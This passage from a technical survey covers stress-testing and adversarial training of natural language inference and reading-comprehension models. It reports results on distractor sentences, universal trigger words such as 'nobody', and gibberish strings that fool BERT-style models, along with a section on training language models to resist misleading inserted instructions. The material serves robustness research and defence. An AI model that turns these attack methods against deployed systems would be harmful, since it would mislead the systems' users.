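- **The original score falls.** The challenge data conflict with the original data in some way. The labels may occur in different proportions, for example, or one dataset may contain shortcuts that the other doesn't.

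Results can also fall between these.

### Results on the stress tests

The experiments used five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues and two models from before BERT. ESIM combines recurrent networks with a mechanism that aligns words in the premise with words in the hypothesis. The decomposable attention model also aligns words but ignores their order. The two models gave similar results:

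| Stress test | Performance gap | Original accuracy | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | almost closed | held | training data |
| Negation | almost closed | held | training data |
| Spelling errors | mostly remained | held | model |
| Length mismatch | mostly remained | held | model |
| Numerical reasoning | closed | fell substantially | conflict between datasets |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, to close more than 90% of the performance gap on word overlap and negation, though the phrases "and true is true" and "and false is not true" had lowered the scores of other models of that period by about 20 points.

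The evidence for a weakness in the model is less clear. ESIM's gap on length mismatch was only 2.5 points before inoculation, so there was little to close. The spelling result is more informative. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of ESIM that reads individual letters, which should help it recognize misspelled words, but extra examples did little for that version either.

Numerical reasoning looks at first like a success. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and decomposable attention did so with 750. But it's hard to believe that a model could learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and Liu and colleagues found an easier explanation in the test itself. It has 7,596 examples, a third for each label, and three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" get most of them right:

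| Where either phrase appears | Examples | Label to predict | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 1,235 | contradiction | 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | 2,664 | neutral | 2,532 |
| Only in the premise | 3,697 | entailment | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | | 6,233 (82%) |

The rules don't involve any numbers. A model that learned them would score 82% on the challenge set without doing any calculation, so a high score after inoculation isn't evidence of numerical reasoning. The rules could also explain why accuracy on the original data fell. Most MultiNLI examples contain neither phrase, and a model that followed the first rule would label all of them as contradictions.

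Unbalanced labels cause a similar problem. In the antonym stress test, every correct answer is "contradiction", so a model fine-tuned on it can score 100% by giving that answer to everything, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary examples. Liu and colleagues left this test out because the result would not show whether the model had learned to handle antonyms.

### Do the diagnoses hold for newer models?

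Newer models provide a way to check these conclusions. If spelling errors and length mismatch exposed a weakness in the models, a better type of model should handle them even with the same NLI training data. If word overlap and negation exposed a gap in MultiNLI, a better model trained on MultiNLI should still fail on them.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same tests on three large pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on MultiNLI and did not inoculate them. Accuracy on the matched genres, in per cent, was:

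| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |

Both predictions hold. The gap was 2 to 3 points on length mismatch and 5 to 7 on spelling. On word overlap and negation the average gaps were 23 and 30 points, more than the 17 and 23 points that the 2018 models lost. The check isn't perfect, because these models differ from the 2018 models in data as well as design. Before their NLI training, they were trained on far more ordinary text, which probably included many misspelled words.

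Aspillaga and colleagues also tried adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis repeatedly. XLNet's accuracy fell about 20 points when the phrase appeared once, but rose with each repetition and almost returned to normal. If the model simply couldn't handle irrelevant statements, adding more of them should have lowered its accuracy further. The recovery fits better with an odd gap in what the model learned from MultiNLI, of a kind that a few examples can fill.

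Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The best scores were about 90% on length mismatch and spelling, 83.1% on word overlap and 76.8% on negation. The model with the best negation score scored 14.4 points lower on that test than on ordinary examples.

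### From diagnosis to remedy

All the negation examples, in training and in testing, end with the same five words. A model could close the gap by learning to disregard that one phrase, and still fail when someone adds a different one. A developer who wants a robust model therefore needs more evidence than this experiment provides. The limitation hardly matters for diagnosis, since the experiment tested whether the model could adapt at all.

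The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, is another difference. Liu and colleagues tried several and reported the one that gave the best challenge score. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it slightly overstates the challenge scores and ignores performance on ordinary examples. A developer might prefer a learning rate that closes 80% of the gap between ordinary and challenge scores without lowering accuracy on ordinary examples.

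Accuracy is also a poor measure of consistency, as the flip rates for BERT showed, so a developer would want to compare the model's answers to each example with and without the insertion. The developer would need several training runs too, because identical copies of BERT differed widely on challenge sets in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues.

### Forgetting and "lossless" inoculation

A neural network trained only on new data can lose abilities it learned earlier, because nothing in the training rewards keeping them. When the loss is severe, it is called catastrophic forgetting. The stopping rule in step 4 limits forgetting but doesn't prevent it, as the numerical reasoning results show.

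Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, changed how the final model is chosen. For each number of challenge examples *k*, they fine-tuned many versions of a model with different learning rates, training lengths and, for BERT, random seeds. They then kept the version *M* with the highest average of the two scores:

½ [*S*challenge(*M*) + *S*original(*M*)].

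They called this lossless inoculation. Their challenge data consisted of eight "fragments", sets of computer-generated sentence pairs that each cover one aspect of logic. Six deal with topics such as negation, counting, conditionals and comparisons. For example, if John is taller than Gordon and Erik, we don't know whether Erik is taller than Gordon. The other two involve replacing a word with a more general or more specific one, as in going from "all dogs danced" to "all poodles danced". The values of *k* ranged from 50 to 3,000.

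Before inoculation, BERT scored 47.3% on the logic fragments and 62.8% on the word-replacement ones, although it had trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI. After inoculation, the average scores in per cent were:

| Model | Six logic fragments | Two word-replacement fragments | MultiNLI | Change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 83.7 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | 72.0 | −5.9 |
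| Decomposable attention | 71.7 | 93.5 | 66.1 | −6.7 |

BERT learned the fragments with only a small loss of accuracy on its original task, often after a few minutes of training. The older models lost more accuracy and didn't learn the fragments as well. Decomposable attention had particular trouble with comparisons. This isn't surprising, because it ignores word order, and "John is taller than Erik" contains the same words as "Erik is taller than John".

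The small loss depended largely on selecting the version with the best average. Richardson and colleagues found that all the models were sensitive to the learning rate, and that other versions were often prone to catastrophic forgetting. Someone who inoculates BERT once, with default settings, may therefore lose much more than 1.3 points. The result also depends on the model retaining some of its original NLI knowledge. Models trained from scratch on individual fragments could master nearly all the fragments, but did worse than guessing on the standard benchmarks.

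The name "lossless" promises too much, because an average can rise while one of its parts falls. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied the same selection rule to sentences with "not". Holding flowers entails holding plants, but negation reverses the direction: "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". The correct label was either "entailment" or "neutral", half the time each. The words that changed between premise and hypothesis in the test were all different from those in the fine-tuning examples, so memorizing word pairs would not help. Accuracy in per cent was:

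| Model | Negated, before | Negated, after | SNLI, before | SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 22.9 | 95.5 | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | 37.9 | 93.5 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | 39.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

BERT's score of 2.2% means it almost always treated the negated sentences as if "not" were absent. It had little chance to learn otherwise from SNLI, which has only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences. Yet adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, barely changed the results. Ordinary data can contain a word thousands of times without including the kind of example that teaches a model how the word works. In such cases, the model can still learn this from a small set of well-chosen examples.

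ESIM got the best score on the negated sentences but lost 31 points on SNLI. This result satisfied the rule because the average of ESIM's two scores still rose, from about 64% to 77%. Richardson and colleagues mention the alternative of choosing the version with the best challenge score from those whose original score has not fallen much. This is probably the better rule for a developer with a working product.

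Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, came to much the same two rules for language models. One maximizes the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities, which selects the same model as the average does. The other maximizes the gain while limiting the loss to a fixed amount ε:

choose the settings with the largest gain, subject to loss ≤ ε.

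In one experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to call software tools. Compared with the settings that gave the highest score on the new task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on that task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities, such as coding and mathematics. None of their new tasks was NLI, but the lesson matches that of Richardson and colleagues: much of the forgetting that looks unavoidable comes from choosing settings only by the score on the new task.

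### Mixing the examples

Mixing original training data with the challenge examples is another way to limit forgetting. *VAULT* (2025) trains NLI models on one original SNLI example for every four adversarial ones. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used equal amounts of SNLI and challenge data, drew a new random sample of SNLI for each pass, and cut the learning rate to a fiftieth of its earlier value. The challenge data consisted of pairs with the same hypothesis but different premises and labels, one from SNLI and one newly written by a language model. The share of pairs in which ELECTRA-small labeled both examples correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the training used 14,631 newly written examples, far more than a small inoculation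 set.

Mixing also helps when a model has to cope with several kinds of edit. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, studied a version of NLI in which the premise is a table of facts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 500 examples of one kind of edit at a time, and then on 500 of each of the five kinds together. Before this training, its accuracy on the original test was 72.7%. The results, in per cent, were:

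| Edit to the hypothesis | Accuracy before | After training on this edit | Original test after training on this edit | Accuracy on this edit after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 57.3 | 59.2 | 75.3 | 57.0 |
| Paraphrase | 67.1 | 66.8 | 73.6 | 65.6 |
| Negation | 46.9 | 71.9 | 66.9 | 66.1 |
| Changed number | 67.2 | 85.4 | 62.1 | 82.0 |
| Changed location | 70.2 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 80.5 |

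Training on typing errors and paraphrases, which do not change the correct label, barely improved accuracy on those same edits. Training on the other three edits, which can change the label, raised accuracy on them by 16 to 25 points but lowered accuracy on the original test by 6 to 17 points. Part of the gain may be another effect of unequal labels. If most changed numbers and places turn a true statement into a false one, the model can improve by answering "contradiction" more often. That would explain why training on numbers also raised accuracy on locations, to 83.0%, and lowered it on paraphrases, to 57.6%.

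Mixed training kept most of the gains and left accuracy on the original test at 72.6%, although accuracy on a second test with unfamiliar types of table fell from 62.3% to 59.2%. Training on one type of edit at a time worked much worse. In one sequence, the model was trained on numbers first and typing errors last, and its final accuracy on numbers was 56.1%, 11 points lower than before any of this training. A developer who inoculates a model again for each new weakness therefore risks losing the earlier gains.

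Even a balanced mixture of original and challenge examples can't remove every trade-off in accuracy. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) also reports inoculation on table-based NLI, with counterfactual examples. Accuracy rose on such examples but fell on the original tests, though the researchers had hoped one model could handle both.

### Language models

Researchers have seldom repeated the 2019 experiment on recent language models. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned three older models on their mixture of edits, and accuracy improved for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B but not for a small version of Flan-T5.

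They also tried using the prompt instead of training, describing one kind of edit and giving a few worked examples. With the prompt about typing errors, GPT-3.5 did better on all five kinds of edit than it had with no examples. The other four prompts helped with typing errors, negation and paraphrases, but not with changed numbers or locations. Much of the improvement came from having worked examples at all, since ordinary, unedited ones raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy on the edited hypotheses from 57.6% to 64.2%. The prompt about typing errors raised it to 67.1%, while the other four raised it to between 61% and 63%. The tests had only 300 items for each kind of edit, so differences of this size are uncertain.

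Negation remains difficult for some current models in other tasks. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent language models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers were the same as without "not" (here, "Madrid"). Fine-tuning reduced these errors, but the standard methods damaged general abilities more than a training objective the researchers designed for this purpose. Their objective requires a larger change of preference when the model was more confident in its original answer.

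## Training on inserted irrelevant text

The inoculation experiments on word overlap and negation added the same few words to every example, and logically those words could not change the correct label. Training a model to ignore irrelevant text in general requires more varied insertions, most of which are not guaranteed to preserve the label. If an insertion changes the correct label but the example keeps its old one, the model learns from an incorrect label.

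### Which insertions preserve the label

Whether an insertion is safe depends on which sentence it goes into. Let *p* be the premise, *h* the hypothesis and *s* the added statement. Adding *s* to the premise supplies more information and takes none away, so whatever followed before still follows:

if *p* entails *h*, then "*p* and *s*" entails *h*.

"Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", and it still does if the premise also includes "A tractor stands by the gate". But adding a statement to the premise of a neutral pair can change the label, because the statement may supply the missing fact. For example, the hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral under the original premise, but it becomes an entailment if the premise continues "They are puppies chasing a stick" and a contradiction if it continues "Both dogs are twelve years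 old".

Adding a statement to the hypothesis gives the premise more to support:

*p* entails "*h* and *s*" only if *p* entails *h* and *p* also entails *s*.

The premise about the dogs does not mention a tractor, so it does not entail "There are animals outdoors and a tractor stands by the gate". Adding the tractor clause to the hypothesis therefore changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, although adding it to the premise did not change the label. The premise still entails "There are animals outdoors and true is true", because "true is true" is a tautology, which every premise entails.

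| Original label | After an addition to the premise | After an addition to the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | entailment | entailment if the premise entails the addition, otherwise neutral or contradiction |
| Neutral | any of the three labels | neutral or contradiction |
| Contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

These rules hold when entailment is strict and the added text is compatible with the premise. The labels in SNLI and MultiNLI follow a looser standard. Most people would probably accept that "A man is holding a guitar on a stage" entails "A man is performing", but change their minds if the premise added that he was packing up after the show. An added sentence can also change whom a later "he" or "she" refers to. So unless the insertion is a tautology, someone has to check at least a sample of the altered pairs.

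### Learning to skip a position

Even with correct labels, a model may learn an easier way to cope with insertions than judging whether they matter. The clearest evidence comes from reading comprehension, a different task in which a model must find the answer to a question in a given paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made this sentence by changing details of the question so that it asked about something else, then combining it with a made-up answer. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the added sentence was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution", which shares many words with the question but does not answer it.

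An insertion is safe in this task as long as it does not contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang read 100 of the inserted sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that did. The inserted sentences lowered the average F1 score of 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when a model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

They then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, from scratch on the original data plus altered copies with a distractor at the end of the paragraph. They tested it on similar distractors, and on a variant that put the distractor at the front and used different made-up answers:

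| Test | F1, original training data | F1, with distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the front, new made-up answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retraining closed 87% of the performance gap on distractors like those in the training data, but only 12% of the gap on the variant. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual made-up answers. In the altered training examples, the last sentence never contained the answer, and the made-up answers came from a short fixed list that used "Jeff Dean" for every person.

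An NLI model could learn the same shortcut. If all the insertions in its training data follow the last "and" of the hypothesis, it may learn to ignore everything after that word. It would then label "There are animals outdoors and true is true" correctly, but would also label "There are animals outdoors and they are asleep" an entailment when the premise describes two running dogs.

### Varying the place and the wording

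Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove these cues, again in reading comprehension. They put each distractor at a random place in the paragraph. For the made-up answer they picked another answer of the same type, such as another person or place, from anywhere in the training data. Altered examples made up 20% of the training set. The results, in F1, were:

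| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the front | At a random place | At the front, new made-up answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With fixed distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained on fixed distractors scored 52.0 when the distractors were moved to the front, while the model trained on varied distractors scored 77.5. With distractors at the end, the model trained on varied distractors scored 2.6 points lower than the other model, which could use its shortcut there.

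Most of the improvement came from varying where the distractors were inserted. A model trained with distractors always at the front scored 79.8 on tests with distractors at the front and 60.2 on tests with them at the end. Training with them always in the middle worked much better, with scores of 74.3 and 74.7 on the same two tests. This may be because the middle of a paragraph is harder to recognize than its first or last sentence, which makes position less useful as a shortcut. The choice of made-up answers mattered less. A model trained with a fixed list of them lost 3.7 points when the test used new ones.

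Wang and Bansal also gave the model extra inputs that marked where the question and paragraph contained synonyms or antonyms of each other's words. When the training data included varied distractors, these inputs raised the score on distractors at the end of the paragraph from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on ordinary questions. Without distractors in the training data, the inputs made little difference, presumably because ordinary training questions rarely require a model to distinguish a word from its antonym, such as "domestic" from "foreign".

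Placing distractors at random does not remove every shortcut, however. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) inserted distractors at random places in the passages of multiple-choice English exams. Each distractor combined an altered version of the question with one of the wrong options. Training on such examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on them from 62.3% to 88.0%. The same model scored only 82.1% on ordinary questions, which suggests that it was using a shortcut.

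To find out what the retrained model had learned, Si and colleagues inserted the question and the *correct* option into the passage. This should make the task easier, and the original model answered 95.8% of these questions correctly. The retrained model answered 19.7% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In its altered training examples, an option that appeared in the passage next to the question's words was always wrong, and the model had apparently learned to reject such options.

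This shortcut was probably easier to learn here than in Wang and Bansal's experiments. The correct answers in the exam dataset do not normally appear word for word in the passage, so nearly all the options that did were wrong answers that had been inserted. In the dataset that Wang and Bansal used, the correct answer always appears in the paragraph. Wang and Bansal did not try inserting helpful sentences, so their results do not rule out a milder form of the same problem.

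The obvious remedy is to include insertions that affect the label. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* does this for NLI, where adding information to a premise can turn a neutral pair into an entailment or a contradiction. It takes premises from Wikipedia and inserts random dates of birth and death after a person's name. In one example, the actress's name in the premise becomes "Emilia Clarke (April 25, 860 – November 9, 920)". The hypothesis "Emilia Clarke died in April" would be neutral without the dates but is now a contradiction. In other examples, the hypothesis is about someone else, and the dates are irrelevant. The three labels occur equally often, so neither the presence of an insertion nor its position reveals the label.

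Before training on such examples, three models scored between 29% and 31%, no better than guessing. Afterwards, ESIM scored 96.8% and an early pretrained transformer scored 99.3%. The decomposable attention model reached only 47.0%, because it ignores word order and cannot determine which date comes first. Accuracy on the original examples also rose slightly for all three. Models had to use the insertions to do well on the test, but these had the same format as those in training, so the experiment does not show whether the models would find a relevant fact in a freely written sentence.

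### One word added to every hypothesis

Even a single word can change a model's answer on nearly every example. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that have this effect when they stand at the front of any SNLI hypothesis, and called them universal triggers. They selected the words using ESIM and decomposable attention, and then also tried them on a version of decomposable attention with different word vectors, which had played no part in the selection. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on pairs with each correct label, for one of the triggers they found:

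| Correct label | Added word | ESIM, before | ESIM, after | Model not used in selection, before | Model not used in selection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5 | 0.03 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.6 | 0.5 | 83.0 | 13.6 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 60.7 |

The decomposable attention model labeled 99.43% of the entailed hypotheses as contradictions when "nobody" was added to the front. The triggers are largely words crowd workers left in SNLI that give away the label. "Nobody" has the strongest statistical association with contradiction of any word in the hypotheses, and Wallace and colleagues could lower accuracy nearly as much by adding other words strongly associated with contradiction. Adding "tv", for example, reduced decomposable attention's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.45%.

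These figures somewhat overstate how wrong the models are, because the insertions do not clearly preserve the label. "Sad" and "scared" were also strong triggers for entailed pairs. If a reader takes "sad a man is sitting" to mean "a sad man is sitting", and the premise does not mention his mood, the correct answer is "neutral" under the rule for additions to the hypothesis. "Nobody a woman makes a purchase" has no definite meaning. Doubtful labels matter less in a test with an effect this large than in training, where the model learns from each of them.

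Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, applied the inoculation method to triggers. They took ELECTRA-small, already trained on SNLI, and fine-tuned it for one pass through 6,000 training examples, half of them unaltered and half with a trigger word in front of the hypothesis. The accuracy in per cent was:

| Test | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
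|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, before | 90.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| Random word added, before | 71.2 | 84.0 | 91.6 |
| Trigger added, before | 25.8 | 25.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary examples, after | 88.9 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Trigger added, after | 90.1 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

A small amount of training removed the effect of the triggers but lowered the model's score on ordinary examples by up to two points. The trained model scored slightly higher with a trigger than without one. Chance could explain such small differences, but so could a new shortcut. In the examples that Verma and Agarwal print, each trigger appears with the label it was meant to attack. For instance, "nobody" comes before an entailed hypothesis. If the training set followed the same pattern, "nobody" at the front would have predicted entailment. However, they describe the triggers in the training set as uniformly distributed, which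 may mean that every trigger appeared equally often with every label. In that case the model could not have learned this shortcut.

In both studies, inserted words changed few predictions on contradictions, but the researchers explain this differently. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment mainly when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise, and a fixed word cannot increase that overlap. Verma and Agarwal point out that contradictions contain more give-away words of their own, which outweigh the added one. Verma and Agarwal's results fit a combination of the two explanations. Before fine-tuning, the model labeled only about 1% of contradictions as entailments, with or without a trigger, as expected from the overlap explanation. Adding a trigger raised the share labeled neutral from 8% to 16%, and the give-away words may have kept that increase small.

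Verma and Agarwal did not search for new triggers after fine-tuning, though an attacker would. A model that has learned to ignore "nobody" at the start of a sentence may still fail when a different word is inserted.

### Looking for new weaknesses during training

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack*, repeat the search during training. Citing Jia and Liang's experiment, they argue that a model can easily learn to ignore an added string, so they replace the whole hypothesis with a meaningless one instead of inserting text. For example, RoBERTa-large labeled "a exceeds lowly herein1974" as entailed by every premise in SNLI's validation set.

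Their method, TUNAS, changes ordinary fine-tuning as follows:

1. At 40 evenly spaced points in the training, a program looks for strings of five to seven words that the current model labels as entailed by many unrelated premises. It keeps those that succeed on more than a third of a sample.
2. The model continues to train on ordinary batches of SNLI or MultiNLI.
3. After a randomly chosen 30% of these batches, the model also trains on an equal number of pairs that combine a premise with one of the strings. The label is always "neutral".
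4. At the next search the old strings may no longer work, so the program collects new ones that do.

Before this training, the strings that the search found fooled the models on more than 79% of premises on average. When Lin and colleagues trained BERT with TUNAS and searched again, the average fell below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed by less than half a point. The second search gives stronger evidence of robustness than a test on the old strings would, because it could find new weaknesses in the trained model.

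The improvement also held for strings of up to 23 words, although the model had trained only on strings of five to seven. It was smaller on grammatical sentences. To test these, Lin and colleagues selected the 300 real hypotheses from the datasets that the model most often labeled as entailed by unrelated premises. With TUNAS, the rate at which these sentences fooled the model on SNLI fell by 31 points for the smaller BERT and 21 points for the larger one. On MultiNLI, the sentences initially fooled only the larger BERT, and the rate fell by 27 points. The model had therefore learned more than to label gibberish "neutral," but much of the improvement was on gibberish.

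In another test, Lin and colleagues looked for strings that a model scored as strongly entailed by one premise. Human judges found the TUNAS model's string more closely related to the premise than the ordinary BERT's in 84% of their judgments. For a premise about a young man standing and staring at something, one of the TUNAS model's strings was "A human human is standing staring at something", while the ordinary BERT's were mostly nonsense. This suggests that the TUNAS model relied more on the premise.

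The "neutral" label is not always right, however. Lin and colleagues reason that no string can follow from every premise, but tautologies do, and a vague sentence can follow from a large share of photo captions. After training on SNLI, the most successful string against the smaller BERT was "human person played outside", which still worked on 32% of premises. SNLI has many captions about people playing outdoors, so some of these answers were probably correct, and training the model to avoid the correct ones would make it worse. Even so, 32% is a high rate for one string, and on MultiNLI the best string against the larger BERT reached 39% in unfamiliar genres.

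All these tests replace the entire hypothesis, so they don't show whether a TUNAS model would also be robust to "nobody" inserted before a real hypothesis, which, unlike the meaningless strings, shares words with the premise.

### Compound sentences built by rules of logic

The phrase "and true is true" is safe because of its logical form, and other logical forms can provide much more varied examples with guaranteed labels. *LogicAttack*, by Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues (2023), starts from SNLI or MultiNLI pairs in which *p* entails *h* and builds longer pairs from them. Some also bring in a second, unrelated pair:

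| Rule | New premise | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens | If *p*, then *h*. Not *h*. | Not *p*. |
| Transposition | If *p*, then *h*. | If not *h*, then not *p*. |
| Constructive dilemma | If *p*₁, then *h*₁. If *p*₂, then *h*₂. Either *p*₁ or *p*₂. | Either *h*₁ or *h*₂. |

If *p* is "An older man is getting a haircut" and *h* is "A man is getting a haircut", modus tollens gives a premise ending in "No man is getting a haircut" and the hypothesis "No older man is getting a haircut". The new premise entails the new hypothesis whatever *p* and *h* mean. Nakamura and colleagues used six such rules, in eight forms, and added a ninth form that negates the hypothesis, which turns entailment into contradiction.

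They counted how often a model mislabeled the new versions of pairs it had originally labeled correctly. A RoBERTa-large model trained on SNLI mislabeled an average of 76.1% across the nine forms, ranging from 1.1% for the negated hypotheses to 99.7% for modus tollens and one form of transposition. GPT-4 mislabeled 20.0% of the SNLI versions and 41.4% of the MultiNLI ones. Language models have improved since then, and o4-mini made very few errors on transposed questions in Gu and Chen's tests, described earlier.

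Nakamura and colleagues built about 9,000 examples from 1,000 SNLI pairs and added them to the SNLI training set. RoBERTa-large's failure rate on the new forms dropped from 56.1% to 0.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples stayed at 91.6%. The 56.1% differs from the 76.1% above because it is for a model they trained themselves for the comparison.

The excellent result may not reflect logical reasoning, because the training and test examples followed the same nine patterns, and in eight of them the correct answer was always "entailment". A model could get nearly everything right by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contained "if" or "either". A better test would include arguments that look similar but are invalid. For example, "If an older man is getting a haircut, then a man is getting a haircut" and "A man is getting a haircut" do not entail "An older man is getting a haircut",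 so the right label is "neutral".

Errors in the data also hint that the retrained model uses a shortcut. GPT-3 wrote the negated sentences, and a check of 500 found about 2% of them wrong. Since the nine forms contain 15 negations in total, roughly 3% of the examples should have at least one faulty negation. Some of those faults must change the correct label, yet the retrained model gave the expected label more than 99% of the time.

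### Distractors and language models

Language models now read web pages, search results and long conversations, much of which is irrelevant to the task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured how irrelevant text affects performance on 11 benchmarks of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use, but not NLI. They added to each problem either a random document or a misleading text, which a language model had written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the random documents and to 48.0 with the misleading texts.

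They then compared two ways of training models to handle added text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training a model to reproduce collected example answers. NLI models normally learn this way too, except that their answers are single labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Both methods used the same training set. Some questions came with a distractor, some with a useful hint, some with both and some with neither, so a model that ignored all added text would miss the hints.

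Lee and colleagues tried two versions of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only a correct final answer. The other also gave a reward if the model, while reasoning, quoted or paraphrased the useful part of the text. Average scores with misleading texts were:

| Model | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
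| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. The DeepSeek model seems to be an exception, but its gain depends on how Lee and colleagues calculated the average. They used the harmonic mean,

*n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ),

in which one very low score pulls down the whole result. The DeepSeek model's score on a test of handling retail customers rose from 0.8 to 3.9. Without that test, its average would have been 20.3 before supervised fine-tuning and 20.4 after it, so there was no general improvement. The same calculation for reinforcement learning with a reward for the answer alone gives a rise from 20.3 to 32.1.

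Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of supervised fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. The models had already learned to reason at length, and imitating answers from another source may have disrupted that ability. Reinforcement learning trained them on their own answers, which probably changed them less. If this explanation is right, the poor results depend on the quality and style of the imitated answers, and better ones might do less harm. The results would also be weak evidence about fine-tuning an encoder such as BERT on NLI labels, because an encoder has no long reasoning to lose.

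The extra reward for using the right source improved all three models a little further. When only the final answer is rewarded, a model also gets the reward for guessing correctly or for giving a memorized answer without reading the text. Jia and Liang's model similarly got full credit in training for correct answers that it found by skipping the last sentence. Rewarding use of the right source means these shortcuts earn less reward, but someone has to mark the useful text in every training example.

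*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) combines the two methods, with supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The added text consists of instructions for solving a task, and all the instructions in the training data are misleading. This carries the same risk that Si and colleagues found, since a model might learn to reject every instruction. The evaluation therefore uses two measures. If *S*₀ is the score without instructions, *S*B the score with bad ones and *S*G the score with good ones, then

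robustness = *S*B − *S*₀

utilization = *S*G − *S*₀.

A model that ignored all instructions would score zero on both robustness and utilization. The aim is to raise robustness to zero or above while keeping utilization positive, which requires the model to distinguish good instructions from bad ones.

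## Training on paraphrased examples

Unlike some insertions, paraphrases are not logically guaranteed to preserve an example's label, so the results of training on them depend heavily on how developers write and check them.

### From a sentence to a new training example

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write one or more paraphrases of the premise, the hypothesis or both.
2. Discard paraphrases that seem to differ in meaning from the original.
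3. Give each remaining pair the label of the original pair.
4. Train the model on the original and the paraphrased pairs.

The simplest way to produce paraphrases is a rewriting rule, which a program applies wherever it fits. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, derived such rules using machine translation. One such rule might shorten "What is" to "What's". They tested the rules on reading comprehension, questions about images and sentiment analysis, but not on NLI. The rules caused four times as many errors as the weaknesses that human experts found. Retraining on rewritten examples significantly reduced these errors without reducing accuracy.

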